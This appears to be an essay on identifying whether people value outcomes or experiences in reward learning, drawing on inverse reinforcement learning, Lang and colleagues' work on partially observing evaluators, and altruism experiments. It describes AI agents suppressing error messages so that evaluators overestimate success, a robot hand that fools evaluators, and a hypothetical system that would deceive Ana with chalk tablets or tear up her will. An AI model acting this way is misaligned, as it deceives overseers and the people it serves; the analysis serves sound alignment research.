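A reward for the look of Ana's letters stops matching the outcome-based reward when the post becomes less reliable. If letters are right only 70 per cent of the time, medicine raises the chance of a good letter from 0.46 to 0.58, so it is worth 15 under the reward for letters. Under the outcome-based reward it is still worth 30, because the post doesn't affect her brother's lungs, and it is also worth 30 under the reward on beliefs. A learner that saw Ana keep paying 25 for medicine through a long postal strike could rule out a reward for the look of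 her letters. The learner could keep that hypothesis by giving the same letter a different value for each state of the postal service, but the reward would then depend on what she knows about the post and no longer on sensation alone.

Most people discount a compliment when they know the speaker is flattering them, even if the words sound just as they would from an honest critic. This is common observation, not an experimental result. A reward for the sound of the words can't explain it, but a reward for believing that one has done well can, because words the speaker would have said anyway are no evidence of good work.

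People often respond differently to the same sensation depending on how much trust it deserves. Everyday behaviour is therefore evidence against the view that raw sensations are what people value. It is much weaker evidence against the view that they value felt pleasure, because flattery usually gives less pleasure when a person sees through it.

### Beliefs that are worth more or less than their odds

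The exact tie needs a reward proportional to belief, so that moving from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much to Ana as moving from 80 to 90. People's feelings about odds may not be so even. Let $b$ now be the single probability she gives to her brother being well. If the reward is $100b^2$, which is convex, hope is worth little to her until she is nearly sure. A concave reward such as $100\sqrt{b}$ makes a little hope worth a great deal, and certainty adds less.

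Suppose the medicine has run out, so she cannot act on any news. She gives her brother a 40 per cent chance and can choose whether to receive a letter. Under the convex reward, going without a letter is worth 16. A letter would raise her estimate to 0.857 with probability 0.42 or lower it to 0.069 with probability 0.58, for an average reward of 31.1. She would therefore give up as much as 15.1 in reward to receive a letter that is of no use to anyone. Under the concave reward, going without a letter is worth 63.2 and receiving one is worth 54.1 on average, so she would give up as much as 9.1 to avoid receiving one. The proportional and outcome-based rewards both average 40 with or without a letter.

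Choices about useless news can thus reveal a reward on beliefs if the reward is curved. Choices about the medicine are much less informative. If a letter follows in every case, the medicine is worth 30.4 under the convex reward and 25.8 under the concave one, and a learner would need to see many purchases to distinguish either value from 30. Indifference to useless news is also uninformative, because it would result from either an outcome-based reward or a proportional reward on beliefs.

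The learner must also check that the news really was useless. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best achievable total reward is a convex function of belief even when the reward is proportional, because an agent that knows its situation can pick actions that suit it. If a letter came in time to help Ana decide whether to buy the medicine, she might pay for the letter whichever reward she had.

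Economists have studied belief-based rewards as a theory of anticipation. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to people who have feelings about the future. Leahy later gave fear, suspense, hopefulness and anxiety as examples. Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make choices inconsistent over time. For example, in January Ana may plan to spend her savings on a treatment for her brother in June, partly for the five months of hope the plan will give her. By June she has already had the hope, so only her brother's health is left to justify the price, and she may cancel. This can happen only if she didn't expect to cancel, because otherwise the plan would have given her no hope. Cancelling would be some evidence of a belief-based reward, although people drop plans for many other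 reasons.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, examine whether the same theory can explain why people seek some news and avoid other news. In their model, a decision maker chooses which signals to receive so as to maximise the expected utility of his resulting beliefs, and he updates by Bayes's rule. They conclude that the model has several shortcomings as an explanation of people's odd attitudes to information, as long as it keeps Bayesian updating.

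Part of the difficulty follows from the law of iterated expectations. If Ana is a Bayesian and expects a letter to bring good news, she is already hopeful, and she can't expect reading it to make her more hopeful on average. So expecting good or bad news doesn't by itself give her a reason to open the letter or leave it sealed. Only the way her reward curves as she becomes more hopeful can do that.

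The proof assumed that people follow Bayes's rule, so if real attitudes to news require beliefs that depart from it, the tie is only approximate for real people. How much this helps a learner depends on how well people know their own biases. If Ana doesn't know about a bias, it changes what she believes after the letter but doesn't affect her earlier purchase, which remains just as ambiguous.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

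The same mathematics applies when people judge an AI system's work from a partial record, such as a log or a video. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed evaluators who compare two courses of events from such records. The evaluator's reward depends on what really happens, but she sees only observations. She forms a belief about what happened in each case and chooses between them by the softmax rule, using the reward she expects given that belief ($r_b$ in the notation used here).

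Standard training assumes that the evaluator sees everything. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, a learner with this assumption infers a reward for how good things look to her. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to her isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy appears to perform better because it makes her overestimate how well it does by more. The other is overjustification, where the policy lowers its real performance to make her underestimate how well it does by less.

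In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of an empty log, the agent learns to hide its failures. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it recounting last week's work. The adviser is well informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

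Lang and colleagues also prove a result that parallels the case of Ana's remembered forgery. If the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons by Bayes's rule, her estimate of how good the policy is will be correct on average. She could even judge the policy without observing anything, by working out what it would achieve. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They then ask what a better learner could infer if it knew the evaluator's beliefs. Write $G$ for the true return, meaning the total reward of a whole course of events, and $B$ for the table of probabilities that she assigns to the possible courses of events after each observation. Another return function $\tilde{G}$ produces exactly the same feedback if and only if

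$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant. $G'$ lies in $\ker B$, which means it averages to zero under her beliefs after every possible observation. It also lies in $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, which means it can arise from adding up rewards for single states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, such a $G'$ can change which policy is best.

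In the software example, the evaluator's feedback leaves her values ambiguous, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases equally likely and values each at 10, she gives the same feedback as if she valued success with suppression at 20 and success without it at 0. A learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could therefore still conclude that she wants errors hidden. In a second example, where the agent can choose between silent and wordy logs, her feedback determines the return completely, because no assignment of rewards to single states produces a change in the return that averages to zero under her beliefs.

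The ambiguity also disappears when observations are noisy but informative versions of the states and the evaluator is a Bayesian who rules nothing out beforehand. Ana's letters meet this condition. Without medicine, a good letter leaves her belief in recovery at 0.857 and a bad one leaves it at 0.069. If her choices show that she values the good letter 78.8 more than the bad one, a learner that knows her beliefs can divide 78.8 by the difference between them, 0.788, and find that she values recovery 100 more than illness. If the letters carried no information, both would leave her belief at 0.4, and the learner could not do this calculation because the difference would be zero.

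It isn't enough for each state to produce its own pattern of letters. Lang and colleagues give a three-state counterexample in which one state's pattern is exactly halfway between the other two. If the pattern for a brother's partial recovery were halfway between those for full recovery and illness, the learner could raise the values of full recovery and illness, lower the value of partial recovery to compensate, and still predict the same feedback.

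None of this shows whether people value outcomes or experiences. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator values what happens, and ask which events she values. If Ana put 100 on being certain that her brother is well, and nothing on his health, she would also value the good letter 78.8 more than the bad one. So even when her comparisons leave no ambiguity among outcome-based rewards, an experience-based reward can still fit all of them.

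Lang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard training failed. By accounting for what the evaluator could see, the method found the best policy in three of them. Ambiguity remained in the fourth setting and in one of the three successes, so they attributed that success to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity to begin with. The simulations gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no one could do for a real person in a complicated environment.

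A learner also can't simply infer the beliefs from the behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that the same behaviour generally fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. In its model, an agent tries to succeed at least once and may never find out whether it has. The paper proves that an agent acting optimally can be described as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it has. Ana might similarly keep sending medicine after several letters with good news. She may believe that her brother is still ill, or she may think he is probably well and send it in case he isn't, since it would matter only then.

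Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, continue the earlier work with a less demanding account of belief. They argue that people more plausibly think in features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, than assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. A belief is then a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The evaluator's score is found by multiplying each strength by how much she values that feature and adding the results. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the observations are varied enough that every combination of features that can occur can be built by scaling and adding them. Suppose she cares about a firm grasp and a smooth movement. If every video convinces her of both or neither, we can learn only the sum of the two values from her scores. Adding a video that she believes shows a firm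 but clumsy grasp would let us work out each value.

Nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, though this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

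Lang and Forré's motivating case is a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and a ball. Evaluators sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré would attribute the approval to the grasp that the evaluators thought they saw, and train the robot to perform one. This seems right for the robot, because hardly anyone would suppose that the evaluators wanted only to believe that the hand had grasped the ball. But if a false letter relieved Ana by saying that her brother had recovered, the same rule would attribute her relief to his recovery. It would therefore assume that she values the outcome, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

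## What kind of choice would tell them apart?

To find out what Ana values without assuming the answer, a learner needs separating choices. In these, what Ana experiences must not match the facts under at least one option, she must know this when she chooses, and the mismatch must be larger under some options than others.

Most of the cases so far don't meet one of these conditions. When letters are honest, the experience matches the facts. Ana can't act on a mistake she doesn't know about, and a habit of pessimism she does know about affects all her options equally.

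We can combine the conditions in one expression. Take an outcome-based and an experience-based reward that agree whenever experience matches fact. Let $g(a)$ be the amount by which option $a$ is worth more under the experience-based reward, calculated with the probabilities Ana has when she chooses. In the softmax model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$ is $\beta$ times the difference in their rewards. The log odds that the two hypotheses predict therefore differ by

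$$\beta\,\big(g(a) - g(a')\big)$$

If this is zero, the choice carries no evidence. If it isn't, all three conditions hold.

The prices also affect how much evidence the choice gives. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that $g$ is 2 units higher for a forged letter than for medicine. If the medicine is 1 unit better than the forgery under the outcome-based reward and 1 unit worse under the experience-based reward, Ana buys it with probability 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second. A learner then needs about seven such choices on average to go from even odds to 20 to 1. If the medicine is so cheap that it is 5 units better under the outcome-based reward and 3 units better under the experience-based reward, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the learner needs about 105 choices on average when the outcome-based reward is the true one.

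### Five kinds of choice

The table lists five kinds of choice that might meet the conditions. For each one, it gives the main confound, which is the most likely alternative explanation for what Ana does.

| Choice | If only outcomes count | If only experiences count | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving money to her children in a will | She gives up comforts now so that they will have more after her death | She leaves only what she has no use for | She enjoys the prospect while she is alive |
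| Paying for a treatment whose result she will never learn | She pays as much as she would if letters came | She pays less, because no good news will follow | She still believes that the treatment probably worked |
| Accepting a forged letter and forgetting that she did | She pays nothing for it | She pays for it, and may prefer it to medicine | She doubts that it would fool her, or she dislikes lying |
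| Getting news that she can't act on | She pays nothing to get it or to avoid it | She pays to get it or to avoid it, unless her reward is proportional to belief | The news may have a use after all |
| Taking a drug that lifts her mood | She pays nothing for it | She pays for it if pleasure counts, but not if only beliefs do | She doubts that it is safe or that it would work |

The confound in the second row is serious. Suppose no more letters will ever come. If Ana remembers sending the medicine, she will still believe her brother has a 70 per cent chance of being well, and if she remembers keeping the money, she will believe 40 per cent. The medicine is therefore worth 30 to her under a proportional reward on beliefs, just as it is under the outcome-based reward. If she will never learn the result, we can rule out only that she pays for the relief of hearing good news. We can also rule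 out a reward on her later beliefs only if she expects to forget whether she paid. Her later belief would then be the same either way, so paying would be worth nothing under that reward and 30 under the outcome-based one.

The timing of Ana's will can help show whether she values experiences or outcomes. If she collects one unit of reward for each year in which she believes that her children will have enough to live on, a will is worth 40 units when she signs it forty years before her death and about 0.02 when she signs it in her last week. Her children get the same money in both cases. A large sacrifice shortly before death would therefore be evidence that she was not acting for a reward that builds up with time. But dying people have few other uses for money, so for the sacrifice to be large, Ana would have to give up something she could still enjoy.

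Buying useless news or the drug would show only that Ana gives some weight to experiences. Evidence that she gives weight to outcomes has to come from her choices about the will, the treatment and the forgery.

In ordinary life, people can relieve their own distress at someone else's suffering without helping. Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that the easiest way to do this is often to turn one's thoughts away from the suffering. Ana could leave her brother's letters unopened and take up gardening. If she wanted only to stop feeling distressed, this would be easier than medicine. Sidgwick reported that he could distinguish the impulse to escape his own distress from the impulse to relieve the other person's suffering. His evidence is introspective, and a defender of experience-based reward can answer that Ana can't control her thoughts so easily, or that she would still feel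 guilty while gardening.

### What an experimenter could learn

These choices rarely come up without the confounds, so somebody would have to arrange them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) calculated how much a learner gains from being able to arrange them. In their setting, the learner picks an environment, watches how someone acts in it, and then picks another. The states and their rewards stay the same, but the learner decides where each action leads.

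Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why observed behaviour may not identify a reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that a reward can be rescaled or have a constant added to it without changing behaviour, which they compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when rival rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one the learner observed.

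One of their examples is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may also value square $y$ a little, but its path doesn't show this. Suppose the experimenter then moves the walls so that $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ is four. If the agent now goes to $y$, the experimenter learns that it values $y$, and learns something about how much it values $y$ compared with $x$.

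An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state needs few environments. The method starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and, in each state, lets the person choose between staying there and moving to its partner. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.

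The experimenter then measures every other state against these two. In each state, the person can stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If she takes the gamble, the state is worth no more to her than the gamble's average value, so the experimenter raises $\alpha$ for the next round. If she stays, the experimenter lowers it. Each round halves the range in which the state's value can lie.

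For $d$ states and an error of at most $\epsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. With 1,024 states and an error of at most one part in a thousand, it takes ten rounds to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten rounds of gambles to bring the error within that limit. The total is thirty environments, but the experimenter has to see what the person would do in every state of each one.

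Less powerful experimenters also do much better than passive observers. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only build walls. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried still misjudged some square by more than 5. With 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best and seemed to have stopped falling.

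For Ana, the gambles would measure the weight $w$ that she puts on outcomes. Take the mixed reward, with each part worth 1 when things are good and 0 when they are bad. The best situation is that her brother is well and she believes it, which is worth 1, and the worst is that he is ill and she believes it, which is worth 0. If he is ill and she believes he is well, the situation is worth $1 - w$. The experimenter offers her a choice between this last situation and a gamble that gives the best one with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. She is indifferent when

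$$p = 1 - w$$

If she switches from the comforting falsehood to the gamble at $p = 0.3$, her weight on outcomes is 0.7. Ten choices would determine that weight to within a thousandth.

This assumes that she never makes a mistake. Amin and Singh's agent always acts optimally, and their method permanently discards half of the remaining range after each answer, so a single wrong answer can discard the true value. People's answers are also least reliable when two options are nearly equal, and the method's questions converge on such choices. With a real person, the experimenter would have to repeat the questions and treat the answers as uncertain evidence.

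The experiment would be hard to run for other reasons too. The experimenter would need to control whether a sick man recovers, and Ana would need to believe the experimenter had that control. She would have to understand the deception when she chose it and know nothing about it afterwards. She would also have to make every choice before the deception began. Amin and Singh's agent always knows which state it is in when it acts, but once Ana is deceived, she can't tell whether her brother is sick or healthy, so nothing she does then can show which she would prefer.

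Even this experimenter couldn't separate a choice from the experience of making it. When Ana chooses, she knows what her choice will do, and that knowledge may be pleasant or painful.

### Satisfaction at the moment of choice

Suppose Ana signs her will. She won't be there when her children inherit, so she seems to care about something beyond her own experience. A defender of experience-based reward can reply that her reward is the pleasure she feels, as she signs, in believing that her children will have enough to live on.

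This reply works for every possible choice. Let $m_a$ be Ana's state of mind as she settles on option $a$, including her beliefs about what will follow. Under an outcome-based reward $R_W$, the option is worth

$$V_W(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,R_W(s)$$

Now define a reward on satisfaction, $R_S$, that gives this same number to her state of mind as she chooses, and zero to all her other experiences:

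$$R_S(m_a) = V_W(a)$$

The definition is consistent, because two options that put her in the same state of mind are options about which she has the same beliefs, and $V_W$ gives them the same value. $R_S$ depends only on her mind, so it is an experience-based reward. It gives every option the same value as $R_W$ does, so in the softmax model, for any set of options $C$,

$$P(a \mid R_S, C) = P(a \mid R_W, C)$$

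$R_S$ matches the outcome-based reward everywhere, whereas the earlier rival, $R_E$, matched it only as long as tracking held. When Ana considers the forged letter, she knows that it would leave her brother's chance of recovery at 0.4, so choosing it gives her a satisfaction of 40. Choosing the medicine gives her 70. She turns down the forgery, as she would if she cared about his health, and the learner's odds don't change. They also stay the same for all five kinds of choice in the table, and for any choice that Amin and Singh's experimenter could arrange.

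The match is exact only if Ana is unusual in two ways. First, she must get nothing from her later experiences, so that an honest letter saying her brother has recovered is worth nothing to her when it comes. If her later belief also counts, with a weight of $v$, and she can have either the medicine or the forgery for free but not both, the medicine is worth $70 + 70v$ and the forgery $40 + 85.7v$, so she takes the forgery when $v$ is more than about 1.9. Second, she must ignore the satisfaction her future choices will bring. If she counted the satisfaction of signing the will tomorrow, she would have a reason to let someone mislead her tonight about how much money there is to leave.

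According to Sidgwick, another sign that someone wants satisfaction in general is a willingness to suppress a desire that keeps being frustrated, because such desires are usually painful. If Ana wanted only to be satisfied over the coming years, she might welcome a treatment that made her stop caring about her brother. Under $R_S$ she would refuse it, because she would know when choosing that it did him no good.

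Choices can therefore be evidence against the versions of the defence that most people would find natural, but not against $R_S$, which copies whatever outcome-based reward we start with.

### Does the satisfaction need a prior desire?

Philosophers discussed this defence long before anyone tried to use machines to infer rewards. Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own welfare. In its most common form, psychological hedonism, welfare means pleasure.

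The best-known objection comes from Joseph Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler argued that our particular passions are for external things, not for the pleasure those things bring. Without an appetite for food, he wrote, we would get no more delight from eating it than from swallowing a stone. By the same reasoning, Ana enjoys signing the will only because she already wants her children to have the money.

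Feinberg (1978) developed the objection in *Psychological Egoism* with a story about Abraham Lincoln, which he warns may be apocryphal. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were close to drowning. He stopped the coach and pulled the piglets out. When the passenger asked where the selfishness was, Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that rescuing the piglets could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared what happened to them.

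Feinberg also argues that even if people always felt satisfied when they got what they wanted, it wouldn't follow that satisfaction was what they wanted. In an example he borrows from William James, an ocean liner burns coal throughout its voyage, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. In fact, people often feel nothing, or feel worse, when they get what they wanted.

In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore distinguishes the cause of a desire from its object. When he wants a glass of port, the idea of drinking it pleases him, and that pleasure helps cause his desire. But he already has that pleasure, so it can't be what he is trying to get. Ana may likewise call the lawyer partly because she enjoys imagining her children living in comfort. The distinction works less well for the satisfaction of signing. Imagining a will doesn't make her believe that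 her children are safe, so she doesn't have that satisfaction yet and could be signing to get it.

A hedonist also has a good reply to Butler, who assumes that the pleasure consists in getting something one wanted. Sidgwick thought Butler had overstated his case. He pointed out that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell come without any earlier desire, and that our basic desires could conceivably all be for pleasures like these. Food may taste better than stones simply because of how tongues work. Similarly, Ana may have a temperament that makes her calm when she believes her children are safe, and she may act for the sake of that calm.

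Feinberg has another argument against the view that people want only satisfaction. If satisfaction means the feeling of having a desire fulfilled, we can ask which desire was fulfilled. The hedonist must answer that it was the desire for satisfaction, and we can then ask the same question again, without end. This is a strong objection to a hedonist who defines satisfaction that way. It doesn't apply to one who says that Ana wants a feeling of calm that certain beliefs happen to cause, because we can describe that feeling without mentioning a desire.

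Some versions of hedonism can't be refuted because they are true by definition. Sidgwick noted that if "pleasant" means only whatever moves us to choose, then "we choose what is pleasant" is a tautology. $R_S$ comes close to this, since we defined it by copying $V_W$. It is a real hypothesis about Ana only if satisfaction is a feeling that could be detected or produced by some means other than her choices.

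According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, most philosophers seem to think egoism was refuted long ago, but Sober and Wilson argued in 1998 that this conclusion was premature. They seem to be right about Butler's argument. It naturally explains why Ana's satisfaction follows her children's prospects so closely, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation or change the probability of any choice under either reward. Feinberg himself allows that some egoists make no logical mistake. An egoist who thinks that people always deceive themselves about their motives is making a factual claim, and Feinberg objects that nobody has produced enough evidence for it.

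Butler also noticed a complication for the outcome-based side, writing that the love of our neighbour can be gratified by the consciousness of trying to do good, or by actually doing it. Ana may want to have done her part, which is a fact about her own mind and conduct rather than her brother's health. She would be glad for a stranger to pay for the same medicine in her place if she cared only about her brother's health, but she might feel that she had lost something if she wanted to be the one who helped.

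### Why a helper still needs to know

$R_S$ and $R_W$ agree about everything Ana does because she always judges her options by the beliefs she has. A system that acts for her can change those beliefs before she chooses. Let $P$ be the system's own accurate probabilities and $P'$ the ones Ana will have after the system has talked to her. If she then chooses $a$, the results are worth

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,R_W(s) \quad \text{under } R_W, \qquad \sum_s P'(s \mid a)\,R_W(s) \quad \text{under } R_S$$

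Suppose the system can describe the real medicine honestly, so that Ana buys it believing that her brother will have a 70 per cent chance of recovery. The honest description is worth 70 under both rewards. The system could instead persuade her that chalk tablets cure 95 per cent of patients. Her brother's chance would stay at 40 per cent, so persuasion is worth 40 under $R_W$ but 95 under $R_S$. A system that maximised $R_S$ would therefore sell her the chalk. It wouldn't need to make Ana forget anything, because she would never have known that the tablets don't work.

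Ana gets her satisfaction from the will when she signs it. If carrying it out takes any effort or money, an executor that maximised $R_S$ would tear it up as soon as she had left the room, and it wouldn't even need to lie to her.

Ana would refuse to hire that executor under either reward. If she knew what an honest executor and a dishonest one would do, choosing the honest one would satisfy her more, because she would believe as she chose that her children would get the money. A system that carried out only plans she had approved with full knowledge would therefore act the same way under $R_W$ and $R_S$. The two rewards lead to different results when the system searches for the highest total reward by means she never gets to consider.

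## What do people choose when they will never learn the outcome, or can avoid learning it?

If Ana will never hear how her brother is, whether she still pays for his medicine might reveal what she values. Psychologists began putting people in roughly this position in the late 1980s, and economists have since offered people several related choices with real money at stake.

### Helping without hearing back

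The psychologists were arguing about C. Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis. His critic Cialdini summarises it as the claim that people can reliably act from pure altruism if they first feel empathic concern for someone else. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. Egoism is broader than experience-based reward, because a person's own welfare includes money and health. But nearly all the egoistic explanations in this dispute are about feelings, and altruism in this sense is an outcome-based reward.

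Batson and Shaw's method for inferring motives amounts to looking for a separating choice. In their example, Suzie is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. He wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John, which suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted to go to the concert.

Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's joy at being better off, which they called empathic joy. In their experiment, they varied whether people expected to hear how their help had turned out, and tried to vary how much empathy people felt. If people help for the joy, empathy should increase helping only when they expect to hear back. If they want the other person to be better off, it should increase helping either way.

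It did increase helping whether or not participants expected feedback. But the experiment had failed a manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment produced the intended state of mind, so Smith and colleagues set this result aside. Instead, they subtracted each participant's reported distress from their reported empathy and split the group at the median score. The higher-scoring half helped no more than the lower-scoring half when no feedback was coming, as the joy hypothesis predicts.

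Batson and Shaw, who were parties to the dispute, doubted that the difference between the two self-reports was a valid measure in this procedure. Sorting people after the fact also creates a general problem, because chance no longer decides who is in which group, and people who report more empathy than distress may differ in other ways that affect helping. Batson and Shaw thought the experiment slightly favoured altruism, but they had little confidence in this and asked for more tests.

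*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments by Batson and his co-authors. In the first, people could help a young woman in need, and only some of them expected to hear whether she had improved. The results were consistent with altruism and did not follow the pattern that the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

Helping without feedback is evidence against a reward for the pleasure of receiving good news. It is much weaker evidence against a reward on beliefs, because the young woman's helpers could still believe they had probably made someone better off, as Ana can when no more letters will come.

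In the other two experiments, people could not help. They heard about someone in need and then chose between a second interview with that person and an interview with somebody else. Before choosing, they read an expert's estimate that the person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being substantially better off by the second interview. The empathic-joy hypothesis predicts that people who feel empathy will choose the second interview more often as the odds improve. Batson and Shaw report no such trend among people who felt empathy, although they chose the second interview more often overall than people who felt little empathy.

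A reward on beliefs never predicted that trend, since a Bayesian can't expect news to make her more hopeful on average. Take the convex reward from the discussion of useless news, $100b^2$, and suppose the interview would settle the matter. At a chance of $p$, it adds

$$100p - 100p^2 = 100\,p(1-p)$$

which is 16 at 20 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent and 16 again at 80. So the experiments count against people wanting the interview for a burst of joy, and they leave this kind of reward on beliefs alone.

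These results are also slightly hard to explain if reward depends only on outcomes, since the participants could do nothing with the news. Batson and Shaw plausibly take the empathic group's greater interest as a sign of concern, but wanting news they could not use suggests that participants gave some weight to experiences. The evidence is weak, because they had to give up nothing for the interview and a little curiosity would have been enough for them to choose it.

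### Easier ways to feel better

Sidgwick observed that we can often relieve our distress at someone's suffering by turning away from it, which suggests another test. In a typical experiment that Batson and Shaw describe, participants watch a "worker" who they believe is reacting badly to a series of electric shocks. They can take the remaining shocks themselves. If they refuse, some must keep watching and others can leave. People who help only to end their own distress should help less when they can leave.

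More than half a dozen experiments used this design. People who felt mostly distress helped less when escape was easy, but people who felt mostly empathy helped at a high rate whether or not escape was easy. This is evidence against the view that the empathetic people only wanted to stop seeing something unpleasant.

But someone who walks out still believes that the worker is getting shocks, so a reward on beliefs would give her a reason to stay and help. So would a reward on pleasure, if the thought went on troubling her. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) took up this objection in *Altruism or psychological escape*. According to *Premature Release of the Prime*, a book chapter on the dispute, Stocks ran two experiments that manipulated psychological escape directly, and both supported altruism. These experiments come closer to what a learner needs than those on physical escape, because if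 Ana expected to stop thinking about her brother, a reward on her later beliefs or feelings would give her little reason to send medicine. The result depends on whether the participants really expected to stop thinking about the person in need.

A defender of experience-based reward could also say that people who walk away feel guilty. Batson and his co-authors tried to remove this guilt by giving people an excuse not to help. In one study, participants read that most of the people asked before them had refused. In another, participants could work on a task that earned them tickets for a $30 raffle or on one that spared someone else electric shocks. Some could tell themselves that they chose the raffle task because they preferred working with numbers to letters.

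In a third study, people could volunteer to take shocks in someone else's place, but they had to pass a test to qualify. When the test was so hard that most people failed, anyone who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try. People who felt little empathy did worse when the standard was hard than when it was easy, while people who felt a lot of empathy did better when it was hard. Batson and Shaw report that excuses didn't reduce helping among the empathic participants in the other two studies either. These results would be decisive only if the excuses removed nearly all the guilt, and it's hard to know how much they removed.

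Another experiment bears on Butler's suggestion that people may want to do good themselves, not only to see it done. Participants expected to be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that they wouldn't get the chance, and in some cases the threat had gone away by luck. If empathic people want the pride of helping, losing the chance should disappoint them even when the other person is safe. But their mood improved when the person was safe, whether or not they had done anything, about as the altruism hypothesis predicted.

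Mood is itself an experience, though, and both kinds of reward predict relief at someone's safety. An outcome-based reward can make a person glad that someone is safe, and an experience-based reward can make that gladness the goal. The study shows only that the gladness didn't depend on being the one who helped.

Batson and Shaw were less sure about Cialdini's own explanation, that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. Researchers tested it by promising some people a pleasant experience whether or not they helped. Cialdini's group reported that the promise reduced helping among people who felt empathy, but admitted that the evidence was weak. Batson's group found no such effect in two studies. Batson and Shaw thought the explanation was probably wrong, but said they might be mistaken.

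Each of these experiments removes one source of good feeling. This can provide evidence against a particular version of experience-based reward, and the versions people find most natural do badly. But the experiments cannot rule out that Ana is rewarded by the satisfaction she feels as she chooses, because no experimenter can remove that satisfaction and leave the choice.

### Gifts that make no difference

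Economists have instead kept the outcome fixed and tested whether people still give. They use "warm glow", a term James Andreoni introduced in 1989, for the benefit people get from the act of giving. A pure altruist cares about the total $G$ that a charity receives, and about her own gift $g$ only as part of that total, while a pure warm-glow giver cares about $g$ but not $G$.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, gave 144 students a choice in which only the warm glow could matter. Each student picked one of ten charities, to which the experimenters would send $10. The student then got $10 of her own and could give any of it to the charity. The experimenters reduced their gift by the amount she gave, so the charity received $10 whatever she gave. In the last session, both amounts were $15.

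Gifts in this experiment did not help the charity, so someone who cared only about what the charity got should have kept all her money. Of the 102 students who later showed that they understood the rules, 57 per cent gave something, and the average gift was about 21 per cent of the money. Crumpler and Grossman note that average gifts were 30 to 50 per cent in other experiments, in which gifts did help the charity.

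Some students may have given out of confusion, because giving was the only possible mistake. In the first two sessions, 77 per cent of the students who understood the rules gave something. In later sessions, a short quiz before the decision made clear that gifts wouldn't change the total, and the figure fell to 51 per cent.

Random error works in the same direction. Suppose students cared only about keeping money and chose among whole-dollar gifts from $0 to $10 by the softmax formula. With $\beta$ at about 0.56 per dollar, 57 per cent of them would give something, but they would give only 13 per cent of their money on average, and large gifts would be rarer than small ones. The real gifts were larger, with small clusters around half of the money and around all of it. Random error of this kind therefore can't be the whole explanation.

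Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge two other explanations. Students may have wanted to save the experimenters money, in which case their reward would still have come from an outcome, but a different one. They may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, although the decisions were anonymous and some might have thought the experimenters wanted them to keep the money.

If we accept the warm glow, the result is surprising for both sides. The students knew that the charity would get $10 whether or not they gave, so they would have given nothing if they were rewarded only for the charity's income or for believing that it had its money. They would also have given nothing if they were rewarded by satisfaction at the moment of choice, and that satisfaction depended only on the charity's income. Instead, they paid to have given. They may have done so for a pleasant feeling, or because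 they valued having given for its own sake.

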